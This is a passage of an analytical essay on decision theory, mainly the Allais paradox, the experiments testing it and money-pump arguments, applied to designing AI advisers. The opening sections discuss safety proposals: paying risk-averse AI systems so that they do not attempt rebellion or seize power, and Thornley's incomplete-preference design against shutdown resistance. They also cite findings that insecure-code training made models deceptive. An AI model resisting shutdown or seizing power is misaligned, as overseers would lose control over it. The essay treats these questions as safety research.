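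A second method adds payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by receiving numerical rewards. The developer sets each payment so that the utility of the AI's total wealth rises in proportion to its total reward. The behaviour that earns the most reward on average then also has the highest expected utility. The developer does not need to know what probabilities the AI assigns to different outcomes. However, a system that pursued only reward would do equally well in training, so good performance would not show that the AI had acquired the intended attitude to money.

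Some evidence suggests that models learn caution from few examples. Forethought cites an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 32 examples. The model then made risk-averse choices between gambles and described itself as risk-averse.

It is harder to know whether caution about small sums carries over to a chance of seizing power. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. It cites early experiments in which Kristina Zhang and colleagues trained language models on low-stakes gambles and tested them at astronomically high stakes. Across several training methods, the risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly. This is encouraging, because the models could have learned a rule that applied only to sums like those in training. But nobody can really offer a model an astronomical prize, and a model that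 answers cautiously about one might act differently given a real opportunity. Imperfect caution also matters more when a single successful rebellion could be irreversible.

Training a model to be risk-averse about money might also change its other traits. Betley and colleagues found that training models to write insecure code could also make them act deceptively and give malicious advice. One explanation is that the training makes a model take on the kind of character who would write such code. A model trained to avoid risk might similarly take on a timid or unambitious character, and could even become too wary to accept the deals the scheme depends on. Forethought recommends testing for such effects and, if necessary, adding descriptions of admirable risk-averse characters to the training data.

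### Giving up completeness on purpose

Thornley has also proposed a design that deliberately violates the completeness axiom, with the aim of producing AI systems that do not resist shutdown. Such a system has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time.

Lacking a preference between two outcomes is different from finding them equally good. Suppose an AI found earning $10 before a shutdown today exactly as good as earning $10 before a shutdown next week. If the second sum rose to $11, the AI would prefer the later shutdown and would have a reason to prevent the earlier one. An AI that lacks a preference between the two can still lack one after the extra dollar is added. Similarly, a person torn between teaching and law will not usually choose law because a firm adds $100 to the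 salary.

The AI also needs a rule for actions that change the chance of shutdown. In Thornley's proposal, it compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time. If blocking the off switch costs $1, the AI will have a dollar less whether shutdown comes today or next week. Leaving the switch alone is better in both comparisons, so the AI leaves it alone, however much blocking it would reduce the chance of shutdown today.

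Violating independence would not achieve this. An agent that follows Buchak's rule has complete preferences, so unless it finds the two shutdown times equally good, it prefers one of them. Suppose it prefers the later one. Since the weight r(p) rises with p, a higher chance of the later shutdown gets a higher score, and the agent will give up at least a little to block the switch. Its attitude to risk affects how much it will give up, but an expected-utility maximiser with the same preference would give up something too.

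An AI with incomplete preferences might make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. For example, if it has no preference between $11 next week and $10 today, it might swap the first for the second, then swap that for $10 next week, and lose a dollar. A developer could prevent this with a rule that the AI never accepts an option worse than one it has already given up.

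## Whether people regard their own Allais choices as mistakes

If most people would disown their Allais choices once they saw the conflict, an AI system that copied those choices would not serve them well. Savage disowned his, but he was defending a theory they violated. Economists have since tested how other people react. They have also studied how often the pattern appears outside Kahneman and Tversky's problems, and whether it reflects a preference or only random error in answering.

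### How robust the pattern is

The Allais pattern depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the choice. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) re-analysed 81 experiments on the common-consequence problem from 29 studies, with about 9,000 observations, and called the pattern "a fragile empirical finding". It is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the largest one, and when each gamble is described as a single list of prizes and probabilities instead of being split into stages. It tends to reverse, with more people choosing 1B and 2A than 1A and 2B, when the risky option gives the best and worst prizes equal chances.

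Kahneman and Tversky's problem had all the features that encourage the Allais pattern. In particular, the middle prize of 2,400 was nearly as large as the top prize of 2,500, so the gamble in the first problem offered little in return for the risk of getting nothing.

The common-ratio form is similarly sensitive to experimental design. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) examined 143 designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations. The effect was more likely when the second problem reduced the probabilities by a large factor, and when the middle prize was close to the largest.

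These reviews do not show that the classic results were due to chance. In a 2020 replication, Ruggeri and co-authors put Kahneman and Tversky's questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced the original result for 94% of the questions, though the effects were somewhat weaker. But they kept the questions hypothetical and changed little except the currency, so their study confirms the pattern under the conditions most likely to produce it.

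An AI adviser mostly handles real and fairly modest sums, for which the Allais pattern is less reliable. The exceptions are decisions about a house or a pension, which involve large, real sums. Experiments provide little evidence about those decisions, because hardly any researcher can afford such prizes.

Because presentation affects the choices, they may not express a settled attitude to risk. Splitting option 1B into stages makes it easy to see the part it shares with 1A, so someone who then stops choosing in the Allais pattern may have noticed a mistake. They may instead regard the staged and unstaged descriptions as different gambles, a possibility that Mongin's point about two-stage lotteries allows.

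*The Persistence of Common-Ratio Effects in Multiple-Play Decisions*, a research poster, covers experiments in which people chose between gambles that would be played many times. The common-ratio effect was smaller on average than with a single play, but in six studies that compared each participant's own choices, it almost always remained the most common pattern. Neither prompts to think about the long run nor participants' skill with numbers made a significant difference to these results.

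### Random error

Slips can produce a common-ratio effect among people who satisfy every axiom. Suppose everyone in a group maximises expected utility, with a utility of 0 for winning nothing, 0.85 for winning 3,000 and 1 for winning 4,000. In Kahneman and Tversky's first common-ratio choice, the sure 3,000 has an expected utility of 0.85 and the 80% chance of 4,000 has an expected utility of 0.80. In the second choice, the 25% chance of 3,000 has an expected utility of 0.2125 and the 20% chance of 4,000 has an expected utility of 0.20. The group prefers the safer option both times, but its advantage shrinks from 0.05 to 0.0125.

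Now suppose that each person misjudges the difference between the options by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both problems. They still pick the safer option 84% of the time in the first problem, but only 60% of the time in the second. If the errors are independent, the pairs of choices come out like this:

| | Safer option second time | Riskier option second time |
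|---|---|---|
| Safer option first time | 50% | 34% |
| Riskier option first time | 10% | 6% |

More than three times as many people make the Allais-type pair of choices (34%) as make the opposite pair (10%), although nobody's preference has changed. Such an imbalance rules out purely random answering, but it does not prove that the choices reflect a real preference. The same amount of error causes more wrong choices when the options are close in value, and scaling down the chances of winning brings them closer together.

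Errors of this kind, however, push choices towards an even split but not past it, so each of these people would still take the safer option more than half the time. Including people who truly prefer the riskier option makes little difference. If 80% of a group take the sure sum in the first problem, errors like these leave at least 55% taking the safer option in the second. Among Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, the share fell from 80% to 35%.

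In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue that pairs of choices reveal little about preferences unless we make strong assumptions about the errors people make, so they ask for valuations instead. With the prizes above, a researcher would ask what sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then what sum, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected-utility maximiser has the same true answer to both questions. Errors scatter the answers people give, perhaps more widely for the second question, but under common assumptions they do not make the answers systematically higher or lower.

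Someone with a genuine common-ratio preference would name a smaller sum in the first question, because certainty makes that sum more attractive. For example, a person who values money in proportion to its amount and gives each probability p a weight of (p + p²)/2, as in the earlier illustration of Buchak's rule, would name 2,880 in the first question and 3,072 in the second.

McGranaghan and colleagues used paired valuations in an online experiment with 900 participants and found no evidence of a systematic preference of this kind. They also gave the same people pairs of choices to show how noise could produce the familiar effect without such a preference.

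In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) dispute this conclusion. They argue that valuation tests are themselves biased, and that expected utility theory makes no clear prediction about them when people's choices are partly random. They propose a stricter test using paired choices and prove that it is unbiased under the common models of random choice. They apply it to existing data and still find that the common-ratio effect is highly prevalent.

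Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks people are given. In *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, participants chose between the options, priced them and rated how happy each would make them. The most common choices followed the Allais pattern, but the most common happiness ratings favoured the safer option throughout. Many people's preferences shifted between tasks. A preference that appears only when people choose could therefore be real even if it does not show up in a test that asks for sums of money.

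The dispute affects how much weight a designer should give a single pair of choices. If a user switched from the safer to the riskier option by mistake, a system that copies the switch reproduces an error the user might not repeat. The system could ask about several similar pairs and check whether the user's choices shift in a consistent direction. Even if they do, existing theories may not describe the pattern well. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, measured both kinds of preference over a wide range of prizes and probabilities and found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility could explain.

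### Gambles without the risk

People might also make a consistent mistake. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) suggests that much of what economists interpret as an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of evaluating a gamble. Oprea asked people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. In an example from the research blog Data Colada, the lottery is a 10% chance of $25. Its mirror pays $2.50 for certain (10% of $25), but the experimenter describes it in a similarly complicated way.

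Participants gave lotteries and mirrors almost the same values. They seemed to distort probabilities even in the mirrors, which involved none, and those who did so tended to do the same in the lotteries. This matters for Allais's problems because the weighting curve that Bleichrodt and colleagues' method removes from a client's answers can produce the Allais pattern. Someone who values 10% of $25 at $5 has made a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk. If the same mistake explains how they value a 10% chance of $25, an adviser has good reason to correct it.

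However, many participants may not have understood the task. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: comment*, point out that 75% of Oprea's participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. These participants also valued a gamble below a plainly worse one (a violation of first-order stochastic dominance) 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. With them excluded, the typical participant no longer treated mirrors like lotteries.

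Oprea (2025) argues in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that this result depends on using the median, and that the average valuations of the remaining participants still show the pattern. Both sides could be right about the numbers. If most of these careful participants valued the mirrors correctly and a minority were badly wrong, the pattern would appear in the average but not in the median.

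Oprea's experiments concern how people value single gambles, so they don't establish that the Allais choices are errors of arithmetic. But an AI adviser could use them as the basis for a check, asking its client to value both 10% of $25 and a 10% chance of $25. If she values the first at $2.50 and the second at $5, her arithmetic is fine, and the adviser needs some other reason to overrule her.

### Arguments from Savage and Allais

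Another approach is to show people that their choices conflict with an axiom and see whether they revise them. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that people's own reactions should decide whether their choices are rational. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes his idea as follows: people who revise their choices after learning about an axiom regard the originals as irrational, while people who keep their choices regard them as rational. This test is generous, since someone might also keep their choices because they didn't understand the explanation.

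In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problems, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and let them choose again. Violating the independence axiom remained the most common response. But the choices were hypothetical, and the sample was too small for much statistical analysis.

In 2024, Humphrey and Kruse published a larger version with 147 participants at the University of Osnabrück, who had a chance of being paid according to any of their choices. Each problem offered a safer and a riskier lottery with 100 numbered tickets, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same in both. Participants whose choices violated independence read Savage's argument for satisfying it. Those whose choices satisfied it read Allais's argument for taking the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second. Everyone then chose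 again.

Many people changed their minds after reading the arguments, but the number of violations hardly changed. Before reading them, 60 people violated the axiom, about half in Allais's direction and half in the opposite one. Afterwards, 61 people did, 50 with the Allais pattern and 11 with the reverse. Most of the people who had started with the reverse pattern had given it up. Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right and that violating the axiom can be reasonable.

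They also find Allais's argument more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people moved from satisfying the axiom to the Allais pattern and only 16 moved the other way. These totals are misleading, because many more people were in a position to make the first move. Judged by the rates of change, Savage's argument was at least as persuasive. Of the 87 people who read Allais's argument, 36% adopted his pattern, while 53% of the 60 who read Savage's came to satisfy the axiom. Even among those who had started with the Allais pattern, between 38% and 48% gave it up.

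Only 17 people, or 12% of the sample, showed the Allais pattern both before and after reading the argument against it, and 54 satisfied the axiom both times. Most of the others changed their choices after reading a short argument, which is a problem for a designer who wants to know what users think on reflection. An adviser that gave only Savage's argument would report that many users regard the Allais pattern as a mistake, while one that gave only Allais's would see many users switch to it.

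Some people may have switched only to please the experimenter. In separate work, Kruse showed some participants one argument and others both, and found no difference in how often the groups switched. This suggests that people were not just following the last thing they had read, although it does not show that they would keep their new choices a month later.

### Rules that choose for you

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people commit to an axiom before they saw any gambles. Their 110 participants, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through a series of simple rules and decided whether to have each one determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. The instructions described the rules as similar to algorithms and represented lotteries as coloured circles. Participants knew only that the lotteries paid between $0 and $30.

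Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants whether they wanted the axioms to make choices for them, which is close to asking whether they want an AI system to satisfy the axioms on their behalf. Most did, and 83% chose independence. Some participants might have accepted any rule to save themselves the trouble of choosing, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of independence would give someone who prefers A to B a mixture containing B instead of an otherwise identical mixture containing A. Only 14% wanted this rule.

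Participants then chose between real lotteries, and 75% of those who had accepted independence violated it at least once. Accepting independence did not make people more likely to follow it. Afterwards, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

Across all six axioms in the study, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes. The average hides large differences, however. The highest rates of revision came from axioms such as transitivity, which have little to do with Allais. The table gives the results for the rules that matter most here, along with an online version of the experiment with 500 participants:

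| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (laboratory) | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of independence (laboratory) | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence (online) | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence (online) | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |
| Branch independence (laboratory) | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Dominance (laboratory) | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |

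In the laboratory, people were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to abandon it. But the online participants treated independence and its absurd opposite almost identically. Many of them may have made their answers consistent without thinking much about which rule made sense, so the online results are weak evidence that people who revise their choices have recognised a mistake.

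Online, participants with above-average scores on a test of careful thinking changed their choices less often than those with below-average scores (27% of cases compared with 36%) and dropped the independence axiom more often (30% compared with 17%). People who dropped the axiom also took longer, typically 41 seconds before their first click, compared with 28 seconds for those who changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the longer times could mean confusion as easily as careful thought.

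The branch independence row is the most relevant to Allais's original problems. Under this axiom, replacing a prize that both options share with another shared prize should not change the choice. Someone who picks 1A and 2B violates it. Participants changed their choices in 12 of the 22 conflicts, and nobody dropped the axiom. This is the best evidence in the study in favor of an adviser that corrects Allais choices, but it comes from one question and very few people.

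People who leave a conflict alone are not necessarily defending their choices. Participants left the conflict alone in almost half of their violations of dominance, although even Allais thought it irrational to choose a plainly worse gamble. Some participants had 20 or more conflicts, and Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs that they left more of them alone as they got tired.

### Why the experiments disagree

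In Osnabrück, participants read an argument that the experimenters attributed to economists. In Ohio, the only argument for changing a choice was the participant's own earlier decision to accept the rule. This makes it harder to accuse the Ohio experimenters of lecturing, but nobody explained to participants why a sensible person might want to violate independence. Participants compared the axiom with an absurd opposite, not with a rule such as taking a guaranteed gain when there is one.

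The Ohio participants also judged the axioms in the abstract, whereas the Osnabrück participants saw how the argument applied to the tickets in front of them. Someone can like a rule about coloured circles without foreseeing how they would have to choose under it when one option is certain. Abstraction might help people disregard a tempting sum of money, but it might equally keep them from noticing the feature of the gamble that they care about.

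Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants also faced pressure to be consistent, because one screen showed them that they had accepted a rule and then chosen against it. They could have removed the conflict by dropping the rule, so the pressure did not have to favour the axiom. But they dealt with each conflict separately, so someone who had broken the same rule three times never saw all three violations together. Seeing them together might have made that person doubt the rule instead of their choices.

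Herweg and colleagues changed several of these features in an experiment with 237 participants in Bonn. They left out the absurd rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". They displayed the gambles so that participants could see what each option would have paid when the other one lost, and therefore why they might regret a choice. Everyone could revise all their choices about an axiom at once, whether or not they had violated it.

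With these changes, only 40% wanted branch independence to choose for them, compared with 82% in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant corrected it and finally accepted the axiom, and as intentional if the participant kept it and finally rejected the axiom. Across four axioms, about 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. For branch independence, the figure was 90.6% (58 of 64 people). It was 86.5% in a separate group of 112 people who saw the gambles without the extra information about regret.

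However, this method has the opposite bias from Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Suppose someone violates branch independence and then clicks through the last stage without changing anything. Herweg and colleagues count the violation as intentional if that person declined the assistant at the start, but put it in a separate category of unclear behaviour if they accepted it. Inaction can therefore add to the count of intentional violations but never to the count of unintentional ones. People may also decline the assistant because they like to make their own choices, even if they have no objection to its rule.

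Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only among people who had first accepted the axiom. When Herweg and colleagues restrict their own data in the same way, the share of branch independence violations that are intentional falls from 90.6% to 62.5%, which is not significantly different from 50%. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from whose violations they count. A designer of an AI system would need to count violations by both groups, because the system will serve users who never accepted the axiom as well as those who did.

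Daniel Benjamin and colleagues used neither arguments nor rules. They asked people to make the same choice twice, once between simple lotteries and once between two-stage versions of them. People who revised their answers after seeing both together tended to bring them into line with independence. Studies that only let people reconsider earlier choices have usually found a similar shift towards expected utility. Comparing their own answers seems a fairer basis for correction than a rule about circles, since people can see what they are being consistent about. But asking someone to match two descriptions of one gamble is a smaller request than asking them to treat 1A and 2A alike.

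### What would favour copying or correcting

In an experiment that could guide AI designers, researchers would give each participant both Savage's argument and Allais's, check that they understood them, and let them choose again with substantial sums at stake. The researchers would retest participants some weeks later with different prizes. They would also ask participants what they wanted an adviser to do for them, because people may tolerate an inconsistency in their own choices but not in a professional's, or the other way round.

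The case for correcting the Allais pattern would be strong if most people who understood both arguments gave it up, stayed consistent in the later problems and wanted the adviser to do the same. The designer would still need to know whether they had settled on both A options, as Savage did, or on both B options. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to measure which pair people settled on.

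The case for having AI systems copy the Allais pattern would be strong if people kept to it after hearing the arguments on both sides, showed it again in new problems, and could explain it by a general policy, such as protecting a guaranteed gain. Those people would meet Mongin's version of Allais's standard for a rational person, and an adviser could apply their policy to gambles they had not seen. Persistence alone would be weaker evidence, since people also persist in choices that nobody would defend.

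The existing experiments do not support a general rule of either correcting users' Allais choices or accepting them as given. In Osnabrück, 17 people kept the Allais pattern, which is some reason not to correct everyone automatically, but a larger number changed their minds, which is a reason not to treat a first answer as settled. An adviser with time to ask could present the arguments on both sides and follow the user's answer. If it has to act without asking, it should not infer much from one pair of past choices, particularly if the options in either choice were almost equally good.

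## Whether an agent that breaks independence can be exploited

People may stand by their Allais choices and still lose money because of them. If the Allais pattern exposes an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable but that leaves it worse off for certain, then a designer has a reason to remove the pattern whatever users think of it. Philosophers disagree about whether the pattern exposes an agent to a money pump, and the answer depends largely on how the agent handles a sequence of choices.

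### Two pennies

Yudkowsky built a money pump from his own version of the problem. The agent prefers a certain $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. At noon an operator rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the agent gets nothing. Otherwise, the operator checks a switch at 12:05. If the switch is at A, the agent gets $24,000. If it is at B, the operator rolls a 34-sided die and pays the agent $27,000 unless it shows 34.

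The switch starts at A. Before noon, A gives the agent a 34% chance of $24,000 and B gives it a 33% chance of $27,000, so the agent pays a penny to move the switch to B. Suppose the die then shows 12. A now gives the agent a certain $24,000 and B gives it a 33/34 chance of $27,000, so the agent pays another penny to move the switch back.

The decision tree has two points at which the agent chooses, one before the die roll and one after it. Four plans run through it:

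| Plan | If the die ends the game (66%) | If the game continues (34%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at A | nothing | $24,000 |
| Pay for B before noon and leave it there | lose 1 cent | 33/34 chance of $27,000, less 1 cent |
| Pay for B before noon, then pay to return to A | lose 1 cent | $24,000, less 2 cents |
| Leave the switch at A, then pay for B | nothing | 33/34 chance of $27,000, less 1 cent |

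The agent ends up following the third plan, which is worse than the first however the die lands. But the last row shows that paying for B after noon buys the same chance of $27,000 as paying before noon, and costs nothing if the game ends early. An agent that knew it could still move the switch at 12:05 would therefore wait, and at 12:05 it would want A and pay nothing. So Yudkowsky's scheme works only on an agent that treats each choice as if it were the last, which *Risk* calls myopic.

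In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) sets a stricter test, in which the agent must know every offer in advance. He requires this because a trader who knows more than the agent can exploit almost anyone, and losing to such a trader does not necessarily mean the agent is irrational.

The losses can be much larger than two pennies. Consider an agent that values money in proportion to its amount and weights each probability p by the average of p and p², the form of Buchak's rule that produced Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio choices. It would pay up to $11.25 to swap a 25% chance of $3,000 for a 20% chance of $4,000. If a first draw then turned the 20% chance into an 80% chance, it would pay up to $120 to go back to a certain $3,000. If the agent is myopic, it could therefore lose about $131 on one lottery. A trader would need a new lottery to exploit it again. An agent that preferred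 A to B, B to C and C to A might instead keep paying for the same three things until its money ran out.

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. He showed that any agent satisfies independence if it carries out the plans it makes and, at each stage, considers only what can still happen. An agent with the Allais pattern must therefore give up one of these habits, and the myopic agent gives up carrying out its plans.

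### Paying to be left alone

A more careful agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account now, which decision theorists call backward induction. In Yudkowsky's game, it foresees that it will want A at 12:05, so it does not waste a penny on B before noon.

Gustafsson's first money pump against violations of independence is designed for this agent. With Yudkowsky's numbers, the switch is already at B, so the agent has a 33% chance of $27,000. A trader offers to go away for a penny. If the agent refuses and the die shows 34 or less, the trader will offer it a certain $24,000 in exchange for the gamble. The agent knows that it would accept, so refusing to pay would give it a 34% chance of $24,000. It prefers a 33% chance of $27,000, even after paying a penny, so it pays. It could have kept the same chance without paying by refusing both offers.

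The trader has sold the agent protection from its own later choice. The agent would also pay for a lock on the switch, and it may refuse free information for the same reason. Suppose it can choose between A and B either before or after seeing the hundred-sided die. If it chooses first, it picks B and has a 33% chance of $27,000. If it looks first, it will pick A whenever the choice matters, which gives it a 34% chance of $24,000. It prefers the first gamble, so it would rather not look. An expected-utility maximiser would make the same choice either way, so it has no such reason to avoid looking. An AI adviser with the Allais pattern might decline to check whether a takeover had cleared before choosing between two investments, and its client would probably find that hard to understand.

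*On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that foresight protects an agent from money pumps. It qualified the claim after Elliott Thornley pointed out that, on the usual definition, an agent that pays for something it could have kept for free has been money-pumped, even if it foresaw the whole scheme.

### A pump for Allais's own problems

The trader's second offer works because the agent prefers a certain $24,000 to the gamble. The choices in Allais's original problems do not guarantee such a preference. Once the shared tickets are removed, the remaining options are a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and someone who chooses 1A and 2B might find these equally good. Gustafsson therefore gives a second money pump that uses only the two Allais choices.

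The agent holds a ticket that depends on a coin toss. On heads it gets option 2A and on tails it gets option 1B, which are the options it likes less. Before the toss, a trader offers to go away for 1 cent. If the agent refuses, the trader will return after the toss and offer, for 2 cents, to exchange 2A for 2B or 1B for 1A. The agent would accept either exchange. Counting the coin toss, its possible results are:

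| What the agent does | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every offer | 5% | 50% | 45% | none |
| Pays the trader to go away | 5% | 50% | 45% | 1 cent |
| Refuses at first, then makes the exchange | 5% | 50% | 45% | 2 cents |

The agent foresees that refusing the first offer would lead to the bottom row, so it pays 1 cent. Judged before the toss, the exchanges do not change the odds of any prize. An agent that cares only about prizes and probabilities therefore pays to avoid trades that were never worth anything to it, so this pump is harder to dismiss than the first.

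### What the argument assumes

To conclude that the Allais pattern is irrational, Gustafsson needs several premises, and his critics reject different ones:

- **A preference has some margin.** If the agent prefers one gamble to another, it will pay at least a tiny amount for it. An agent that never pays for anything escapes, but it is hard to believe that it has a preference if it will not give up a fraction of a cent.
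- **A certain loss makes a gamble worse.** The agent would rather have the same odds and lose 1 cent than have the same odds and lose 2 cents. Buchak accepts a stronger principle than this, and so did Allais.
- **The agent uses backward induction.** The economist Ken Binmore questioned whether an agent should still expect to choose rationally after it has already made an irrational choice. Gustafsson avoids the difficulty by designing pumps in which the recommended first move, paying the trader, ends the game.
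- **Only what can still happen matters.** The philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina reject this premise in different ways.
- **A rational agent does not knowingly pay a trader for something it could have kept for free.** Buchak is among those who object that the free option is not really available at the start, because the agent cannot make its later self refuse the exchange. Gustafsson replies that only the agent's own preferences put the free option out of reach.
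- **The trades are possible.** They may not be if the agent counts how it reached a prize as part of the prize, as defenders of redescribed outcomes propose.
- **A set of preferences is irrational everywhere if it would force an irrational choice in some possible situation.** A designer whose system will never meet such a trader has less reason to accept this one.

The objection about the free option seems a weak defence of the preferences. It shows that paying the trader is sensible for an agent with the Allais pattern. Gustafsson accepts this but criticises the pattern that makes the payment sensible.

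### Keeping to a plan

McClennen argued that an agent can choose the best plan for the whole decision tree at the start and then carry it out, which he called resolute choice. An agent that does this in Yudkowsky's game plans to keep B. It refuses to pay the trader, and when the die shows 12 it also refuses the certain $24,000, so it keeps its 33% chance of $27,000 without paying anything. In the coin-toss version, it refuses every offer and ends up in the top row.

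Gustafsson asks how the agent would come to refuse the trader's $24,000. It might refuse even though it still prefers the money. The philosopher David Gauthier defended such choices on the grounds that the agent does better by following its plan than it would have done by never making one. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason to make the plan, but at 12:05 the agent can no longer choose never to have made one. It is choosing between a gamble and a sum of money that it prefers.

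The agent might instead change its preferences when it makes the plan, so that it no longer wants the $24,000. It then keeps its pennies, but only by giving up the preference that the argument was directed against. In such a case, Gustafsson writes, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".

Or perhaps the plan leaves the agent unable to take the money. Gustafsson thinks this is wrong about humans, who can still depart from a plan they have made. He also points out that the original decision tree did not include the option of binding oneself, which the agent might have to pay for.

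Finally, the agent might care about keeping its plans, or about not being exploited. Taking the $24,000 would then mean breaking a plan, so the agent could prefer the gamble. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to care about an old plan for its own sake once the reasons for making it are gone, just as it is irrational to sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. He treats a separate desire to be steadfast the same way, because a full description of the agent's preferences would already include it. A milder rule, under which the agent keeps its plan unless it prefers not to, gives no protection here because the agent does prefer the $24,000.

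These replies make it hard for someone to claim that they always acted on their Allais preferences, never changed them and never lost anything because of them. The replies do not show that an agent that sticks to its plans loses money.

### Risks that have passed

Machina argues that a risk someone has run can still matter after it has passed. His example, which Gustafsson discusses, resembles the case of the two kidney patients. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and she would rather toss a coin to decide who gets the treat than give it directly to either child. The coin lands heads, so she gives the treat to Abigail. If only the remaining possibilities mattered, she would face the same choice as before and would want to toss the coin again. Since it is reasonable for her to stop, the first toss must still matter.

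By the same reasoning, someone whose die shows 12 could see themselves as partway through a gamble that would probably have paid nothing. They could then still prefer B, as they did before noon, and would have no reason to pay for A.

Gustafsson replies that the toss matters because the mother values fairness, which makes a treat that Abigail wins by a fair toss a different outcome from a treat that her mother hands to her. This seems right about the treat, but it is harder to find anything in the lottery that corresponds to fairness, because at 12:05 the $24,000 will buy the same things whichever numbers the die might have shown.

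Allais's defence of his choices does not help Machina much either. Once the die has shown 12, A offers a guarantee and B does not, so a person who made the Allais choices because they valued guarantees should want A. Machina's agent keeps B, so it needs some other reason for its choices, most obviously that it cares about the original gamble as a whole. Caring about that is coherent, but it means the agent turns down a certain $24,000 because of rolls that did not happen.

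### When the agent is an AI system

Gustafsson says he is defending arguments about rationality, not practical schemes for taking people's money, so he is not troubled by the finding that people do not let themselves be pumped continuously. A designer of AI systems is likely to care more about whether an agent can be exploited in practice, and some ways of avoiding exploitation work better for software than for people.

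A program can compute a complete plan and then carry it out with no ability to depart from it. Some AI theorists think good agents would work like this anyway. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes a 2022 comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who says that every argument for utility he knows assumes an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it learns they are not actual. An "updateless" agent keeps caring about them. It chooses one policy for everything it might observe and sticks to it. The essay concludes that the most stable agents may be those that break independence. Updatelessness alone does not imply this, because an updateless agent can still choose the policy with the highest expected utility.

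Keeping to a plan also requires the agent to know when the plan began. Suppose a developer starts one copy of an agent at 11:55 and another at 12:05, after the die has shown 12. Both copies have B, and a trader offers each a certain $24,000. The first copy keeps the gamble because that was its plan. The second has no earlier plan and takes the money. The copies choose differently even though they have the same preferences and options, and an auditor who examined only the options could not explain why.

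Lost memory causes a similar problem. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that the standard pump works only if the agent behaves as if its current choice were its last. That objection is reasonable for a person who can remember a plan, but an AI system may begin a new session with no record of the previous one. If a client asks it about the switch before noon in one session and after noon in another, it may pay a penny each time, however well it reasons within each session. The developer could prevent this by storing the plan where later sessions will find it.

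Opponents can also study an AI system more thoroughly than they can study a person. Someone with access to a copy could offer it thousands of gambles, find where it breaks independence, and then approach other copies that have no memory of the test. In the common-ratio example, an agent with foresight would pay up to $11.25 to be left alone. A trader who could make the threat convincing could collect up to $11.25 million from a million copies managing people's savings.

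However, satisfying the axioms protects a system only from this kind of loss. A trader who lies about the odds can cheat an expected-utility maximiser as easily as any other agent. An expected-utility maximiser also needs foresight. Gustafsson discusses a trader who offers an endless series of growing sums, on the condition that an agent that accepts every one must return all the money and pay a fee. Each offer looks attractive by itself, but an agent that looks ahead will see that accepting them all would lose money, so it cannot rationally start out with that plan.

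Keeping to a plan creates a difficulty for an AI system that is supposed to choose as its user would. At 12:05 a client with the Allais pattern wants the certain $24,000. If her adviser keeps to the plan, it protects her from the trader but denies her the guarantee she now wants. If it takes the $24,000, it follows her present preference but leaves her open to the money pump. The designer has to decide which of her preferences the adviser represents, and cannot settle this from her two original choices. The adviser could explain the conflict to her before noon and ask which choice she wants it to make if the die shows 34 or less.

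### Whether capable systems will satisfy the axioms anyway

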